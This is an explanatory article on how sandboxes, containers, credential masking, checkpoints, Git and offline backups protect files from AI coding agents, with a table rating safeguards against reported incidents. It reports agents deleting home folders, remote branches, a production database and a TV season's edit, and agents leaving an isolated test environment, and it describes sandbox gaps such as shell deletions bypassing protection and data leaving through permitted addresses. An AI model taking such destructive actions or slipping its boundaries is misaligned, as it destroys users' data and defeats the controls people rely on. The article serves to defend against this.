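A sandbox helps less when the job involves files outside the project. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user describes asking the agent to move a cache from one drive to another and losing about 700 GB. Moving the cache requires access to the second drive, and granting access to the whole drive puts everything else on it at risk.

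Cursor also has a sandbox for terminal commands and a setting called File-Deletion Protection. According to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, this setting covers only the editor's built-in tools, so a shell command such as `rm -rf` bypasses it.

### Containers, virtual machines and cloud sessions

Claude Code's built-in sandbox leaves out much of what the agent uses, but the user can isolate the whole program instead. Anthropic describes several ways to do this.

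Anthropic's sandbox runtime, still a research preview, is the lightest of three ways to isolate Claude Code. It applies operating-system limits to Claude Code itself, so it covers file tools, hooks and connected tools. A development container has its own software and firewall, and the user shares the project folder with it. A virtual machine has its own operating system kernel and provides the strongest separation of the three. Anthropic recommends one of these for anyone who runs Claude Code with permissions bypassed, because the isolation is then almost the only protection left.

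In a cloud session, the agent works on the vendor's servers, where Claude Code uses a virtual machine and Codex uses a container. Claude Code's cloud version keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the agent gets a limited credential, and a separate service checks each request, for example to make sure the agent pushes only to the session's assigned branch. Codex's cloud version makes passwords and tokens available only while it installs the project's software, and removes them before the agent starts. The agent then works offline by default.

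These boundaries can fail. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had left a supposedly isolated test environment in July. The case was unusual because it involved many agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, but it is a good reason not to keep the only copy of anything valuable on the same computer as an agent, however good the boundary is.

### What stays within reach

When Anthropic introduced its sandbox, it wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". Anthropic now warns in its documentation that the sandbox is not a complete isolation boundary, which is more accurate.

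Everything in the shared folder remains exposed. OpenAI's *Permissions* defines write access to include deletion, and Anthropic notes that sandboxed commands can still delete the working directory. A container or virtual machine doesn't change this if the developer shares the original folder with it. The agent can also put faulty code in the project, which the developer may later run outside the sandbox.

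Both local sandboxes let commands read most of the computer by default, so a command may be able to read credentials such as the notes application's hosting token even if the developer keeps them outside the project. The developer can block access to particular files in either product. OpenAI's example blocks every file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers often keep tokens. A container shouldn't contain the token, but OpenAI warns that with full access inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything there, including Codex's own login.

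Claude Code can also mask a credential, so that a command receives only a placeholder. Claude Code then inserts the real token when the command contacts an approved address. Masking makes a token much harder to steal, but the agent can still use it. If the hosting company's address is approved, a command with a masked token could delete the live database.

Data can leave through any permitted address. Claude Code's filter checks the site's name but, by default, not the contents of the connection. Anthropic warns about allowing broad addresses such as github.com, where anyone can have an account. The theft from Claude Cowork depended on a similar gap. Isolation also doesn't stop the agent from sending the files it reads to the company that runs the model, so it is no solution for documents that must stay on the computer.

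### How much work does a sandbox block?

Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. With the sandbox on, Claude Code can run most commands without asking, because the limits apply whatever the command does. This helps people who would otherwise approve prompts by habit. But the figure comes from the company that makes Claude Code, and it doesn't measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented or how much time people spent on commands that failed.

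The figure also predates auto mode, which already removes most prompts. In auto mode, the main reason to add a sandbox is to limit the damage when the classifier is wrong.

Sandboxing stops some ordinary tools from working. Docker, a program for running containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Most database drivers also fail when they connect over the network, because they don't use the route the sandbox provides. If the notes application's test database is a server running on the developer's own computer, a sandboxed command on Linux can't connect to it directly. On a Mac, the developer can allow the connection, but only by also opening every other service on the computer to the agent's commands.

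The developer could instead let the script that runs the database tests run outside the sandbox. The script then has the developer's full access, and if it is in the project, the agent can edit it before it runs. Anthropic recommends reviewing the script each time it runs, which brings back some of the prompts that the sandbox was supposed to remove.

Anthropic's engineers have called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". The maintenance also affects safety, because people may remove the sandbox when it blocks a task. Trębacz and colleagues write that before Auto-review, Codex users had to choose between frequent approvals and full access. OpenAI requires its own staff to keep Codex inside the sandbox, and Codex needs approval to contact an unfamiliar address.

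### Can the agent destroy the backup?

A sandbox is meant to prevent data loss, and a backup lets the user recover if it happens anyway. What matters most about a backup is that the agent can't delete it along with the original.

| Safeguard | Can the agent destroy it? | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's checkpoints | Yes, if it can delete files in the home folder | Changes made by shell commands and most subagents |
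| Local Git | Yes, unless the sandbox makes the `.git` folder read-only | Uncommitted work and files that Git ignores |
| A remote repository | Yes, if it has a credential that can delete branches or overwrite history | Work that nobody has pushed |
| Cloud version history | Not by deleting local files, but possibly if it can control the account | Versions older than the service keeps |
| An offline backup | Not while the disk is disconnected | Everything since the last backup |

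Claude Code saves copies of files, called checkpoints, as the agent edits them, so that the user can restore the files to their state at an earlier prompt. Checkpoints make it easy to reverse a bad edit, but they offer almost no protection against the deletions reported in the news. Anthropic says they record only changes made with the agent's editing tools, and agents usually delete files with shell commands.

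Rewinding to a checkpoint also doesn't undo most edits by subagents, changes the user makes outside Claude Code, or changes to linked files, which can appear under more than one path. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and normally deletes them after about 30 days. Anthropic tells users not to treat checkpoints as a replacement for version control.

Git keeps a much better history, but the local copy is usually inside the project. Codex's default sandbox protects the `.git` folder, so Codex presumably needs extra permission to commit. Claude Code's sandbox protects only parts of the folder. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier by default blocks commands that would discard uncommitted work, and Claude Code first checks whether there is any. Committing before the agent starts is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the classifier recognising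 every dangerous command.

Pushing those commits to a remote repository protects them from anything that happens to the disk. But agents often have credentials for that repository. Anthropic's internal incident log records a case in which an agent misunderstood an instruction and deleted remote branches. In a related example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only the local ones. The repository's owner can reduce this risk by protecting important branches on the server, where the agent's local settings have no effect.

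Synchronisation copies deletions too, so it isn't a backup by itself, but Dropbox and iCloud keep deleted files for a limited time. Deleting local files doesn't remove those copies, though an agent that also controls a logged-in browser might be able to delete them. In the Codex forum thread, one user credits a network drive and the synchronisation program Syncthing with helping after a similar loss.

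An external disk is a good backup only if the user unplugs it, because the agent can reach a connected disk like any other folder. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code's check for dangerous `rm` commands includes connected drives, but it doesn't cover other ways of deleting files. The user should also restore a few files occasionally to check that the backup works.

### Which safeguards would have helped?

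The ratings below are based on an analysis of public accounts of the deletions. Nobody has repeated these incidents with the safeguards in place. "Prevented" means the safeguard would probably have stopped the loss, "recovery" means it would only have let the user restore files, and "neither" means it would not have helped.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

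| Case | Limits on files and network | Git history in the project | Copy on another service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy, September 2026 | Prevented, if the agent could write only to the copy | Neither, because the script damaged it | Recovery of anything pushed |
| Mac home folder, 2025 | Prevented outside the project | Neither | Recovery of anything stored there |
| Home folder mistaken for a backup, August 2026 | Prevented outside the project | Neither | Recovery of anything stored there |
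| Home folders deleted by GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Prevented outside the project | Neither | Recovery of anything stored there |
| Sandbox test on a home folder, August 2026 | Prevented, if a second boundary surrounded the test | Neither | Recovery of anything stored there |
| Antigravity web application | Neither, because the folder was in the project | Recovery, if the history was outside the deleted folder | Recovery of anything pushed |
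| Family photos | Neither, if the photos were in the shared folder | Neither | Recovery, as happened |
| Baude's lecture notes | Neither, if all the files were in the shared folder | Neither | Recovery, as happened |
| PocketOS database | Prevented, if the token or the hosting service was out of reach | Neither | Recovery only from a copy outside the token's reach |
| TV season, October 2026 | Neither, because the agent had access to the server | Neither | Recovery, if the copy was separate from the server |

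The table leaves out checkpoints because they probably would not have helped in any of these cases. It also leaves out offline backups, because a recent one would have allowed recovery in all of them.

Whether a sandbox prevents a deletion depends heavily on which folder the user shares. In the simplified version of the test copy case, starting the agent in `C:\options` would have made both the copy and the live project writable, so a sandbox would have allowed the whole deletion. Starting it in `mirror` should have protected the originals, because a sandbox that resolves links checks where a file really is. But the developer was using Windows, where Claude Code has a built-in sandbox only in WSL2. A virtual machine containing a true copy of the files would have been safer.

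Baude and Davidov could also have shared fewer files. If Baude had given Claude a folder containing only a copy of the notes that needed new page numbers, Claude could not have accessed the syllabus.

At PocketOS, the agent had access to both the database and its backups. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the agent wiped the database in nine seconds. A nightly copy in an account that the agent's token couldn't open would have limited the loss to at most a day's data.
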